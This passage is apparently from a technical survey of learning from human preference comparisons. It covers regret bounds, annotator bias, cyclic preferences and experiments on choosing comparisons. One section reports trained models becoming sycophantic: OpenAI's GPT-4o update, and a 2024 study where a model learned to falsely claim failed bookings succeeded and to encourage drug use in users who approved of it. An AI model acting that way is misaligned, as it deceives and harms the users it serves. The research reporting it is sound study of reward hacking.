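The computation per round grows with the feature dimension d. Inverting the matrix directly takes on the order of d³ operations. Since each answer changes the matrix by a single term zzᵀ, a standard formula can update the inverse in on the order of d² operations, which is about 17 million for 4,096 features. For language models, Li and colleagues reduce this to order d with an iterative method that only multiplies the matrix by vectors. But they replace the accumulated matrix with the Hessian of the current loss plus a damping term that grows during training. The damping is equally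 strong in every direction, so it doesn't record which directions earlier comparisons explored, and the theorem doesn't cover this version. These operation counts exclude the search for the next pair.

The constants in the theorem are also large. It sets

η = ½ log 2 + BL + 1 and λ = 84√2 × η(dL² + BL³).

In the running example, with d = 2, L = 1 and B = √5, λ is about 1,800. One comparison of B with A adds at most 0.25 to H, so it would take about 7,200 such comparisons for the data to outweigh λ in that direction. With 4,096 features and B = L = 1, λ is about 1.1 million, while 30,000 comparisons add at most 30,000 to the sum of H's diagonal entries. With the theorem's settings, the estimate would therefore stay close to its starting point in an experiment of that size.

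### Errors in reward and errors in win probability

A large error in reward can cause only a small error in win probability. If the true difference in reward is 5 and the learner estimates 4, it predicts that the better response wins 98.2% of the time instead of 99.3%. The same error for two equally good responses would change the prediction by 23 percentage points.

This matters in logistic bandits, where a learner shows one item at a time and sees, for example, whether the user clicks on it. Liu and Bakhtiari (2026), in *Learning What to Recommend*, study a learner that explores for T rounds and then recommends a single item. They prove that the loss in click probability is at most of order d/√(κ*T), ignoring logarithms, where κ* is the inverse slope of the logistic curve at the best item, and that no method can do better in general. A flatter curve near the best item makes this bound smaller,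 by a factor of about 12 if κ* is 150 rather than 1. It makes the bound on lost reward larger, because converting click probability to reward near the best item multiplies the loss by κ*, which gives d√(κ*/T).

Das and colleagues use this distinction to defend the √κ in their bound. The best regret bounds for logistic bandits contain κ only in a term that matters less as T grows, but those bounds measure regret in probability. They believe √κ is unavoidable when the gap is measured in reward.

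However, a learner that compares pairs has an advantage over one that shows single items. The slope depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so comparing two responses with very high rewards is still informative if they are about equally good. The inverse slope for the best response compared with itself is 4, whatever its reward. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) shows that this can remove κ from the main term of the regret even when regret is measured in reward, though the learner first has to find two good responses to compare.

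### A comparison response that improves

The guarantee for XPO, the optimistic version of DPO, contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. Xie and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could avoid exponential dependence on R. According to Chen and colleagues, Xie's group conjectured that this dependence might be unavoidable.

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the second response in each pair, which XPO takes from the reference model. As in Li and Yan's second example, two good responses both beat a poor one almost every time. If the good responses have rewards of 8 and 10 and the poor one has a reward of 0, the learner would need tens of thousands of comparisons with the poor one to tell them apart reliably. If it instead compared both with another response of reward 8, they would win 50% and 88% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would be enough.

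Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the comparison model at intervals. In the first interval, the reference model writes the second response in every pair. The learner trains for T rounds, then picks one of the policies from those rounds at random to write the second responses in the next interval. It repeats this about R times.

Within an interval, each new policy maximises

DPO log-likelihood + ω × (average probability that the policy's response beats the comparison model's).

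The second term is the exploration bonus, which uses the probabilities implied by the policy itself. Earlier methods such as VPO put a bonus on reward, but Chen and colleagues put it on win probability. This lets them bound preference regret, defined here as the learner's shortfall in win rate against the comparison model. The bound is of order √(dT), apart from logarithms and a term for the KL penalty, and has no exponential factor.

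Low preference regret is enough to improve on a poor comparison model. Suppose the comparison response has reward 0, the best response has reward 10, and the learner's response wins against the comparison response at most 10 percentage points less often than the best response does. The learner's response then wins about 90% of the time, so its reward is at least 2.2. If the learner makes the same progress in every interval, the comparison response reaches reward 8.8 after four intervals.

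Once the comparison response is nearly as good as the learner's, low preference regret also implies low reward regret. Chen and colleagues prove that if the learner's response a is at most 1 unit better than the comparison response a′, then

r(a*) − r(a) ≤ 20R × [P(a* beats a′) − P(a beats a′)].

Response a beats a′ at most 73% of the time. If the best response a* were far better than both, it would almost always win, and the difference in win rates would be obvious. The factor of 20R replaces an exponential, and the number of intervals adds further powers of R. Reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of dR⁷ log(N/δ)/ε² comparisons, ignoring other logarithmic factors, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. For R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, whereas the number of comparisons implied by the XPO bound grows like e^(4R), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

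The theorem requires that the candidates include the true reward function, that the best policy have a bounded KL divergence from the reference model, and that the KL penalty shrink faster than 1/√T. The main theorem also assumes that the preference probabilities, not just the rewards, are linear in d known features. With K responses to one prompt, a separate feature for each ordered pair satisfies this apart from scaling, but then d is K². An extension replaces d with a more general measure of complexity, which may bring the exponential back for linear rewards. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a result that a closely related measure, the standard eluder dimension, necessarily grows with κ in such models.

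The exact bonus also requires the policy to generate new responses during each update, which Chen and colleagues found extremely slow. They drop the part of the bonus that depends on these responses and prove that the guarantee still holds if the KL penalty is small enough. In their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds and used a reward model as the judge. Their method had a win rate of 92.4% on general prompts, compared with 91.8% for XPO and 91.3% for DPO.

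A separate test of the comparison model used DPO without a bonus. The win rate after three rounds was 91.2% when the current model wrote both responses and 89.4% when the original model wrote one. This fits the theory, but the average reward printed for the third round is higher when the original model wrote one response, which contradicts the paper's discussion. Two entries may have been swapped, since the same DPO procedure has the higher average elsewhere in the paper.

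### Removing κ from the main term

SE-POPO's guarantee covers only the final policy. Two papers from 2026 bound the reward regret of both responses during learning. The method of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, GINOP, chooses the pair with the largest sum of

- the two estimated rewards, and
- the largest disagreement about their difference among reward functions consistent with the answers.

For linear rewards, they prove a regret bound of Õ(d√T + κd³). The first term matches a known lower bound of order d√T, so no method can improve it by more than logarithmic factors. Their theorem assumes a fixed set of options, which corresponds to a single prompt.

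Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, allow the prompt to change in every round. Their algorithm chooses the response with the highest estimated reward as the first response. For linear rewards and an ellipsoidal confidence set, it chooses the second by the deployment-time rule of Li and colleagues, with the uncertainty bonus doubled. They prove a regret bound of Õ(d√(BT) + d²B²κ²) for features of norm at most 1.

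Their proof separates rounds by the error in the estimated reward difference between the two responses shown. If the error is at most 0.25, the two responses' rewards fall short of the best response's by at most 0.75 in total. The two rewards therefore differ by at most 0.75 and the estimated difference is at most 1, so the inverse slope is at most 5.1 however large κ is. Rounds with larger errors may be uninformative, but their number grows only logarithmically with T. The argument works because the learner keeps both responses good. If only the first response counted towards the loss, the learner could pair an excellent response with a terrible one, and the preference between them would be almost certain.

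These results suggest that √κ can be avoided, at least for the average gap. If prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, dividing the regret bound of Zhang and colleagues by T gives a final policy with an average gap of order d√(B/T), plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. This doesn't settle the question for the worst-prompt gap that Das and colleagues use.

The remaining terms are still very large when preferences are one-sided. With κ = 22,000 and d = 10, GINOP's bound becomes smaller than d√(κT) only after about 220 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 4,096 features, this takes more than 10¹⁸ rounds. The extra term in Zhang and colleagues' bound is about 10¹² when d = 10 and B = 5, which is more than the learner could lose in 50 billion rounds.

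More informative comparisons wouldn't remove every exponential factor. The factor e^(2/α) for greedy sampling, for example, doesn't come from one-sided preferences, since Wang and colleagues obtain a bound of the same order when the learner observes numerical rewards.

Removing κ from the main term also takes more computation. Both 2026 methods refit the reward function in every round and then search over pairs of responses and all reward functions still consistent with the answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting each fit from the previous one and taking only a few gradient steps, but their theorem assumes exact optimisation.

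## What the guarantees assume about the person who answers

Sharper analysis can reduce the constants in these bounds, but the proofs still treat people as a source of random answers whose probabilities never change. Most of them share four premises:

- one reward function, which stays the same, determines what people prefer;
- the probability of each answer follows the Bradley–Terry model;
- errors are independent and average out;
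- the system affects the answers only by choosing what to show.

| Premise | Passive | Active | Deployment-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stable reward | Old answers may not match current tastes | Annotators may want different things from users | Tastes can change while the system learns |
| Bradley–Terry answers | A wrong fit depends on which pairs the dataset contains | It depends on the selection rule | It depends on what the system has shown |
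| Independent errors | Annotators may share instructions and biases | The same few people may answer all the rare questions | Only some users answer, and not at random |
| No influence on answers | The recorded answers cannot change | Responses can mislead annotators in general | Responses can exploit what the system knows about a user |

If a premise fails, the estimate usually still converges as data accumulate, but to the wrong value.

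### When no response is best

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, one short, one thorough and one funny, and users fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Thorough | Funny |
| 2 | Thorough | Funny | Short |
| 3 | Funny | Short | Thorough |

Users' combined preferences can form a cycle even when each user ranks responses consistently. For example, two thirds of users may prefer a short response to a thorough one, two thirds may prefer the thorough one to a funny one, and two thirds may prefer the funny one to the short one. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, because the short response would need a higher reward than itself.

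A learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model reaches different conclusions depending on which pairs people compare. If a fixed dataset lacks the comparison between the funny response and the short one, the fitted model predicts that the short one wins 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. An active learner that asks about all three pairs equally often estimates equal rewards and wrongly predicts 50% for each pair. Collecting more comparisons in either way makes the estimates more precise but does not correct them. In deployment, regret no longer has a clear meaning, because whichever response the system settles on, two thirds of users would prefer one of the others.

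The simplest remedy is to include information about the user in the prompt. The reward r(x, a) can then differ between groups, and each group has a best response. But this divides the comparisons among three groups, and the system needs information about each user. If that information is missing, or if one person's own preferences form a cycle, the learner needs a different goal.

### A policy that no rival beats on average

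A policy that gives each of the three responses a third of the time wins 50% of comparisons against any rival policy. If the win rates in the cycle differ, the shares must differ too. For example, if short beat thorough 90% of the time, thorough beat funny 70% and funny beat short 60%, the policy would give the short response 29% of the time, the thorough one 14% and the funny one 57%. Game theorists call such a policy a Nash equilibrium, and one exists even when no single response is best.

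*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* adopts this goal and adds a KL penalty for both sides:

J(π, π′) = average of P(a preferred to a′) − α × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + α × KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

where a comes from π and a′ from its rival π′. The gap of a policy is 50% minus its value of J against the strongest rival. If α is negligible, a policy with a gap of 0.05 wins at least 45% of comparisons against every other policy.

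For a fixed dataset of n comparisons, the paper proposes a pessimistic method. The learner keeps every preference function that fits the answers almost as well as the best one, and judges each policy by its result against the strongest rival under the least favourable of these functions. With N candidate functions, the gap is at most

4√(2 log(N/δ) × C/n).

Here C measures how well the data cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy and every possible rival. Under a single reward, covering one good policy was enough, but now a rival that the data don't cover might beat that policy. According to the paper, real datasets probably cannot meet this condition. It reports an average KL divergence of 456 between two small Google models, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, so a typical response from one was about 10¹⁹⁸ times less likely under the other.

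A learner that collects new comparisons does not need the coverage condition. In each batch, one policy plays the equilibrium for the current estimate, and a second policy, the "enhancer", gives the responses whose results against the first are most uncertain. The number of batches is about twice the eluder dimension of the preference functions. If that dimension is 10 and there are 1,000 candidate functions, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 20 batches of about 490,000 comparisons each, nearly 10 million in total. The theorem guarantees only that one of the policies along the way is good, so the developer needs further comparisons to find it. The theorem also assumes that the learner can compute equilibria exactly, and it does not limit how bad the enhancer's responses can be, which matters if users see them.

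Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use a preference model that resembles the linear reward:

P(a preferred to a′) = σ(φ(x, a)ᵀ Θ φ(x, a′)).

The matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses changes the sign of the number inside σ. Two features are enough to produce the cycle above. If the three responses are equally spaced around a circle and Θ gives each pair a score of 0.8 times the sine of the angle between them, each response beats the next one 67% of the time. If one feature is constant, the model also includes linear Bradley–Terry rewards as a special case.

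Lee and colleagues show that the gap, X, is at most of order e²/α, where e is the typical error in the estimated preferences. Let D be the distance between the learned policy and its strongest rival. If the two policies were identical, the estimation errors would cancel, since any skew-symmetric Θ gives a policy 50% against itself. The gap is therefore at most about e × D, apart from a term of order e². The penalty keeps D below order √(X/α), because a rival that moves far away is penalized more. Combining these bounds gives X ≤ e√(X/α), and so X ≤ e²/α. The argument works for any penalty with enough curvature, not just KL.

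Their greedy method has a total gap over T rounds of at most order

the smaller of d⁴(log T)²/(α C_min) and d²√(T/C_min),

leaving out κ and some logarithms. An earlier bound for greedy sampling under general preferences contained a factor of e^(9/α), which is above 10¹⁹ at α = 0.2. Lee and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the learner already has an exploration policy whose features vary by at least C_min in every direction. This policy writes the second response in every round, and the total gap does not count it. Since C_min is at most 1/d, the first bound is at least of order d⁵, or more than 10¹⁸ for 4,096 features. Like the 2024 method, theirs also requires exact equilibria.

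How often language model developers need to make this trade-off is unclear. The 2024 paper cites psychological evidence of intransitive choices and notes that Bradley–Terry reward models predict only about 70% of human preferences correctly. But if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true and every reward difference were 1, even a perfect reward model would predict only 73% correctly.

The paper also compares a Bradley–Terry reward model with a model that reads both responses together. Both started from the same version of Llama 3. The model that reads both responses was right on 94.8% of reasoning questions in a standard test, compared with 87.8% for the Bradley–Terry model. On chat and safety, the two were within two percentage points of each other. Reading two solutions side by side may make errors easier to find, so cycles aren't needed to explain this result either. In the paper's training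 experiment, an online version of its method beat a policy trained on fixed data in 78% of comparisons, as judged by the simulated labeller. All the baselines were offline, so the improvement could equally be due to the new comparisons or to the more general preference model.

### Mistakes, shared biases and several annotators

Suppose annotators accidentally reverse 10% of their answers. A response that should win 99.3% of the time then wins only 89.5%, and the estimated reward difference falls from 5 to 2.1. For a true difference of 0.1, the estimate falls only to 0.08. The responses stay in the right order in both cases, but the estimated differences are wrong, and collecting more answers of the same quality will not correct them. A developer who knows the error rate can include it in the likelihood, but measuring that rate uses some of the budget for questions with known answers.

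Biases that annotators share are harder to correct. With five annotators whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of their answers is only as precise as that of 2.8 independent annotators. Adding more annotators with the same correlation can never make the average more precise than that of five independent ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a bias that comes from the rater's own state rather than the content of the response, and argues that the reward model can learn it.

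*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that gets feedback from M sources. In each round, all the sources compare the same two trajectories, one from the learner and one from a fixed reference policy. Each source can deviate from the ideal answer probabilities, but its deviations over all T rounds add up to at most ω. The sources' errors are independent given the pair. Regret is the learner's shortfall in the ideal win rate against the reference policy.

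If rewards are linear and the learner knows how its actions change the situation, Shi and colleagues prove a regret bound of

Õ(d√(T/M) + dω).

No method can guarantee a bound lower than about the larger of √(T/M) and ω, where T is the number of rounds, M is the number of sources and ω is the total deviation in the answers. With 10,000 rounds and four sources, √(T/M) is 50. Deviations averaging half a percentage point per answer also add up to 50. If the deviations are larger than that, they matter more than chance, and extra sources help little.

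Treating all the answers as unbiased can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case where an optimistic learner that does this has regret of order ω√T, or T if that is smaller. With 10,000 rounds and an average deviation of one percentage point, the regret is of order 10,000, which is as large as it can be. The learner's confidence set allows only for chance errors, so it can exclude the true preferences, and optimism then leads the learner to repeatedly make bad choices.

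The remedy is to give less weight to a comparison if the plausible reward functions disagree about it much more than earlier comparisons would suggest. A wrong answer to the first comparison of C with A could determine the estimate of C, whereas a wrong answer to the hundredth comparison of B with A hardly changes the estimate of B. The weights limit that damage, but they also slow learning from new kinds of comparison. They require an upper limit on ω, and the guarantee may fail if that limit is too low.

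When the learner must also learn how its actions change the situation, the bound includes a further term of order √T. More annotators don't reduce this term, because they all judge the same trajectories. If every source is always wrong by two percentage points, ω is 0.02T, and no method can guarantee an average regret below that order. More rounds or more annotators with the same bias wouldn't help, so the developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as expert checks, which cost more and can have their own biases.

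### Are the most informative questions the least reliable?

The weighting rule of Shi and colleagues conflicts with active collection. An active learner selects the pairs that the data provide the least information about, and the rule would discount the answers about those pairs. The discount reflects how much one wrong answer could change the estimate, and doesn't imply that people judge those pairs less reliably.

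The learner's uncertainty about a pair depends on how unusual the pair is, but how hard it is for a person to judge depends on whether they understand the responses and how close the responses are in quality. An unusual pair might contain a sensible answer and obvious nonsense, which anyone could judge, or two answers to a specialist legal question, which few people could. The pairs the learner is uncertain about could therefore be harder for people to judge in one pool of prompts and easier in another.

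Rules that favour near-ties select comparisons whose answers are less predictable and especially sensitive to bias. If the true reward difference is 0.1, the better response wins 52.5% of the time. A bias of five percentage points towards longer text could reduce that to 47.5%, making the worse response appear better. The same bias would leave a response that wins 88% of the time clearly ahead.

This link between informative questions and unreliable answers is plausible, but the theory doesn't establish it. A developer could test it by giving several annotators a mixture of selected and random pairs, and comparing how often they agree on pairs with similar reward differences. If answers to the selected questions are less reliable, repeating those questions would reduce independent errors but not remove a shared bias. In the first bound of Shi and colleagues, the chance error per round falls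 like 1/√(TM), so a second independent answer to an old question counts as much as an answer to a new one.

### Annotators who want a particular outcome

Some people may answer strategically. An annotator who slightly prefers C to B, and would honestly choose it 60% of the time, has more influence by choosing it every time. Suppose 10% of annotators do this and the others have no preference. C then wins 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.2 under the Bradley–Terry model. With a KL penalty of α = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of C relative to B by 2.7. With α = 0.02, it multiplies them by about 23,000.

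Strategic annotators of a fixed dataset have to act before anyone knows which model will use their answers. In active collection, they don't choose the questions, but an answer about a rarely compared response can have a large effect. Users of a deployed system can write the prompt as well as judge the responses, so they can aim their influence at a particular subject. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists deliberate steering towards harmful behaviour among the reasons why user feedback can be unreliable.

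The theorem of Shi and colleagues allows deviations that depend on past rounds, so it covers strategic answers as long as each source's total deviation is small. It does not apply if one source lies in every round, even if all the others are honest. More answers help only if they come from people who don't share an aim. Developers can limit the number of answers from one person and require agreement between people with no connection to each other. These measures require extra labels and reduce the influence of an honest minority that knows something the others don't.

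### Who answers, and when

In deployment, most people who see a response give no feedback. Suppose 600 users prefer B and 400 prefer C, but only 5% of the first group answer, compared with 15% of the second. The company receives 30 answers for B and 60 for C, so 67% of users appear to prefer C. A million users with the same preferences and response rates would give the same percentage. Asking a random sample would be better, but it interrupts people, and some will still refuse. The company can also reweight the answers, but only if it can estimate who doesn't respond.

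Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response instead of a comparison. How generous or strict a person generally is affects a thumbs rating directly, but cancels out in a comparison because it affects both responses equally. The deployment-time theorems therefore don't cover thumbs ratings, although Williams and colleagues note that companies usually get this kind of feedback for free.

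Tastes can also change. If C beat B in 73% of the first 1,000 comparisons and people's preferences then reversed, a learner that weights all answers equally would need about 1,000 new comparisons to offset the old ones and rate B and C equally. The learner could keep only the latest 1,000 comparisons, but the standard error of the estimated reward difference between B and C would stay near 0.07, however long the system ran. A fixed dataset cannot show whether tastes have changed since it was collected.

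### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed the release of an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update's training added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

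This was an early assessment, and OpenAI had changed other things at the same time, including how the model used memory and newer data. It did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The case is stronger evidence that users' immediate approval can mislead as a measure of quality. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. If users' immediate approval had been the reward, the update would have looked like an improvement, and a larger trial of the same kind could have made the company more confident in it.

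OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials go well. This means the company sometimes has to overrule what users appear to prefer, perhaps on the basis of a few testers' impressions. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

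Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how optimisation can turn a small bias into a large change in behaviour. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the best policy under a KL penalty, the change in the frequency of agreement is

covariance of g and exp(r/α) under the reference model, divided by the average of exp(r/α).

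Agreement with false beliefs therefore increases if agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(r/α) than the others. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, and people choose the agreeing response in 55% of comparisons, so its learned reward is higher by 0.2. At α = 0.2, the trained model agrees about 40% of the time. At α = 0.02, it agrees almost always. Collecting more answers with the same bias would make the estimate of 0.2 more accurate but would not reduce the agreement. The effect almost disappears if the reference model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because there is little for training to amplify.

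This mechanism doesn't require live users, so a fixed dataset with the same bias would have the same effect. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above the reference model's level, and among policies that meet this condition, the resulting policy is the closest to the normally trained one. But the developer has to recognise false beliefs and agreement reliably. The penalty also doesn't remove existing sycophancy or address biases nobody has identified.

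### When the system influences the answer

Williams and colleagues had already studied a more serious possibility in 2024, when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who responded well to encouragement.

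This happened even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such responses. The conversations contained clues about each user's character, and the model learned to behave harmfully with that 2% while still giving the others appropriate advice. In the theory, a policy chooses a response separately for each prompt, so feedback from the other 98% cannot outweigh feedback from the 2% if the prompt reveals who is asking. Information about the user, which solved the problem of the three groups, also makes this targeting possible. Williams and colleagues expect better exploration to make manipulation more effective.

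One attempted remedy, adding safety examples to the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but otherwise made little difference, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. A second remedy, removing conversations that another language model judged harmful, worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

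Williams and colleagues simulated all the users, and acknowledge that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received more thumbs-up than average.

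The flagged conversations may also have been about different subjects from the others, so the ratings don't show that a user who was offered two responses would choose the more harmful one. Flagged conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues caution that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

One remedy is to have paid annotators judge the responses instead of the user. Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. But annotators know less about what the user needs, and they may not notice a false claim about a booking either. Asking users again weeks later would give them time to discover that such a claim was false, and would fit OpenAI's emphasis on long-term satisfaction.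 But fewer people would reply, and it would be harder to tell which response had caused their satisfaction or regret. Training on later answers would also reward the system for influencing users over a longer period, which some researchers cited by Williams and colleagues consider the more dangerous form of manipulation.

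## What experiments show about choosing comparisons

Recent experiments on language models mostly replace human annotators with a reward model or another language model. The simulated labels don't vary with fatigue or changing tastes, so these experiments test rules for selecting comparisons under easier conditions than in a real project. Even so, the results conflict on whether such rules work better than choosing comparisons at random.

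### Early results from robots and games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested their rule of choosing the pairs of clips on which their reward models disagreed most by comparing it with choosing pairs at random. They used 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and a program labeled every pair by picking the clip with the higher true reward. Random pairs gave better results on some tasks. Collecting all the labels before training more clearly hurt performance, so the timing of the comparisons seemed to matter more than the choice of pairs.

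Longer clips were also much more useful per comparison, though less useful per frame. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning several objectives from preferences, similarly reports that the amount of behaviour in each query mattered more than choosing the most uncertain pairs. Choosing those pairs from a pool ten times as large as necessary improved performance only modestly over random choice. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation that tried to explain the mixed results of 2017, concludes that the benefit of active selection depends strongly on the environment and the task.

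### Selecting 6,400 comparisons from a dataset

Li and colleagues compared random and active selection on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI judge rated the responses. They tested each with both maximum likelihood and their one-pass estimator, and each combination could train on only 6,400 of the roughly 64,000 comparisons. Accuracy is the share of evaluation comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score.

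| Selection and estimator | Llama-3-8B accuracy (%) | Llama-3-8B training time (s) | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, maximum likelihood | 69.51 ± 0.5 | 4,876 ± 47 | 67.36 ± 0.5 | 4,653 ± 121 |
| Active, maximum likelihood | 69.82 ± 0.4 | 4,982 ± 52 | 67.25 ± 0.4 | 4,701 ± 103 |
| Random, one-pass | 68.97 ± 0.6 | 1,456 ± 31 | 66.80 ± 0.5 | 1,312 ± 47 |
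| Active, one-pass | 70.43 ± 0.3 | 1,489 ± 36 | 67.11 ± 0.5 | 1,325 ± 54 |

Compared with random selection and maximum likelihood, the full method is 0.92 points more accurate on Llama and 0.25 points less accurate on Qwen. Holding the estimator fixed isolates the effect of selection. With maximum likelihood, active selection changes accuracy by +0.31 points on Llama and −0.11 on Qwen. With the one-pass estimator, the changes are +1.46 and +0.31. Of these four changes, only the 1.46-point gain is larger than the two stated errors combined. Li and colleagues conclude that their selection strategy outperforms random selection, but the Qwen results don't support that as a general claim. The computational saving is much clearer, since the one-pass estimator cuts training time by about 70% on both models.

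The experiment also provides little evidence about the uncertainty rule in the theorem, because the practical version replaces the norm under H⁻¹ with a rule that picks the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. This rule can leave out a good response indefinitely. Average accuracy is also a weak test of what the policy will do. In the earlier example with four responses, a reward model could predict nearly every comparison well and still lead a greedy policy to a bad response.

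To test passive collection, Li and colleagues trained on 30,000 randomly drawn comparisons. The one-pass estimator reached a lower loss and a higher evaluation accuracy than maximum likelihood fitted by stochastic gradient descent, both with the two models on UltraFeedback and with Llama on a mixture of preference datasets. Neither method chose its comparisons, so these results concern only the estimator.

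One experiment simulated deployment by dividing the dataset into 20 chunks and processing them in order. The proposed rule shows the response with the highest estimated reward and another from near the top. With both models and both estimators, it earned more cumulative reward than showing random pairs, the best and worst responses, or the best and second-best.

If the estimates were accurate, comparing the best and second-best responses would earn the most in any single round. That pair's lower total suggests that the estimates were still poor and that more varied comparisons helped to improve them. The simulation supports some exploration during deployment, but it did not measure regret, and 20 chunks are too few to check whether regret grows like √T.

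### A tenfold saving over offline training

Asghari and colleagues report a much larger benefit. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model using the Gemini-based judge described earlier. They measured the win rate, which is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the judge prefers the trained model's response to the original model's. Their best method matched an offline method that used 200,000 answers, with fewer than 20,000 of its own.

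For each prompt, the current model writes 16 responses. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all attached to the same language model, predicts which response would be preferred in every possible pair, and the system selects the pair on which the predictions vary most for comparison. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer, so comparing them would provide little information. They varied most for "positive" and "Neutral."

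But the tenfold saving does not measure the benefit of this selection alone, because the best method also updates its models throughout collection and trains the language model more for each answer. The offline method uses one pair of machine-scored responses per labelled prompt, in both orders. The online methods use two pairs from each labelled prompt and two more from a new prompt, mostly chosen for their large differences in estimated reward.

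The online methods have another advantage, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. It adds a small positive constant to the language model's training signal for a response, which is normally the response's estimated probability of winning minus ½. Without the nudge, performance collapsed after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model worked less well than the nudge.

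A fairer test of selection compares it with the online method that picks two of the 16 responses at random, since both update their models in the same way. Selection improved the win rate further in this comparison. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters, and its more complex output network did not help the other methods. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains, but the tenfold figure is for the two combined.

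They also predict that the saving would reach a factor of 1,000 at one million answers. This comes from fitting the curve

win rate = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of answers and a and b are fitted constants. The offline curve would have to remain accurate up to one billion answers, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment. Such predictions are very sensitive to b. If b is 0.1, halving the share of losses takes 1,024 times as many answers, but if b is 0.11, it takes 545 times as many. The tenfold saving is a measurement, while the thousandfold saving is a guess about what would happen far outside the data.

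### Random selection in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolates the choice of comparisons more directly. It compares two online methods. In both, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares selected pairs, and DPO updates the model. The methods differ only in which pairs the judge sees.

The experiments covered four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, trained to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. Each task used 10,000 examples, and each run had 625 training steps. The judges were three open reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. The active method first selects the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are. From these prompts, it selects the response pairs whose rewards, as implied by DPO's formula, differ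 most.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Some of these differences are substantial:

| Task, model and judge | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1% | 49.0 ± 0.9% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5-mini | 58.1 ± 2.7% | 51.6 ± 1.4% |
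| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2% | 66.4 ± 1.0% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9 ± 19.9% | 75.9 ± 20.2% |

The errors are standard deviations over three runs. In the third row, the difference of almost 19 points is far larger than the variation between runs, so the active rule made the results worse. The last row favours active selection, but the results vary too much for three runs to show whether it is better.

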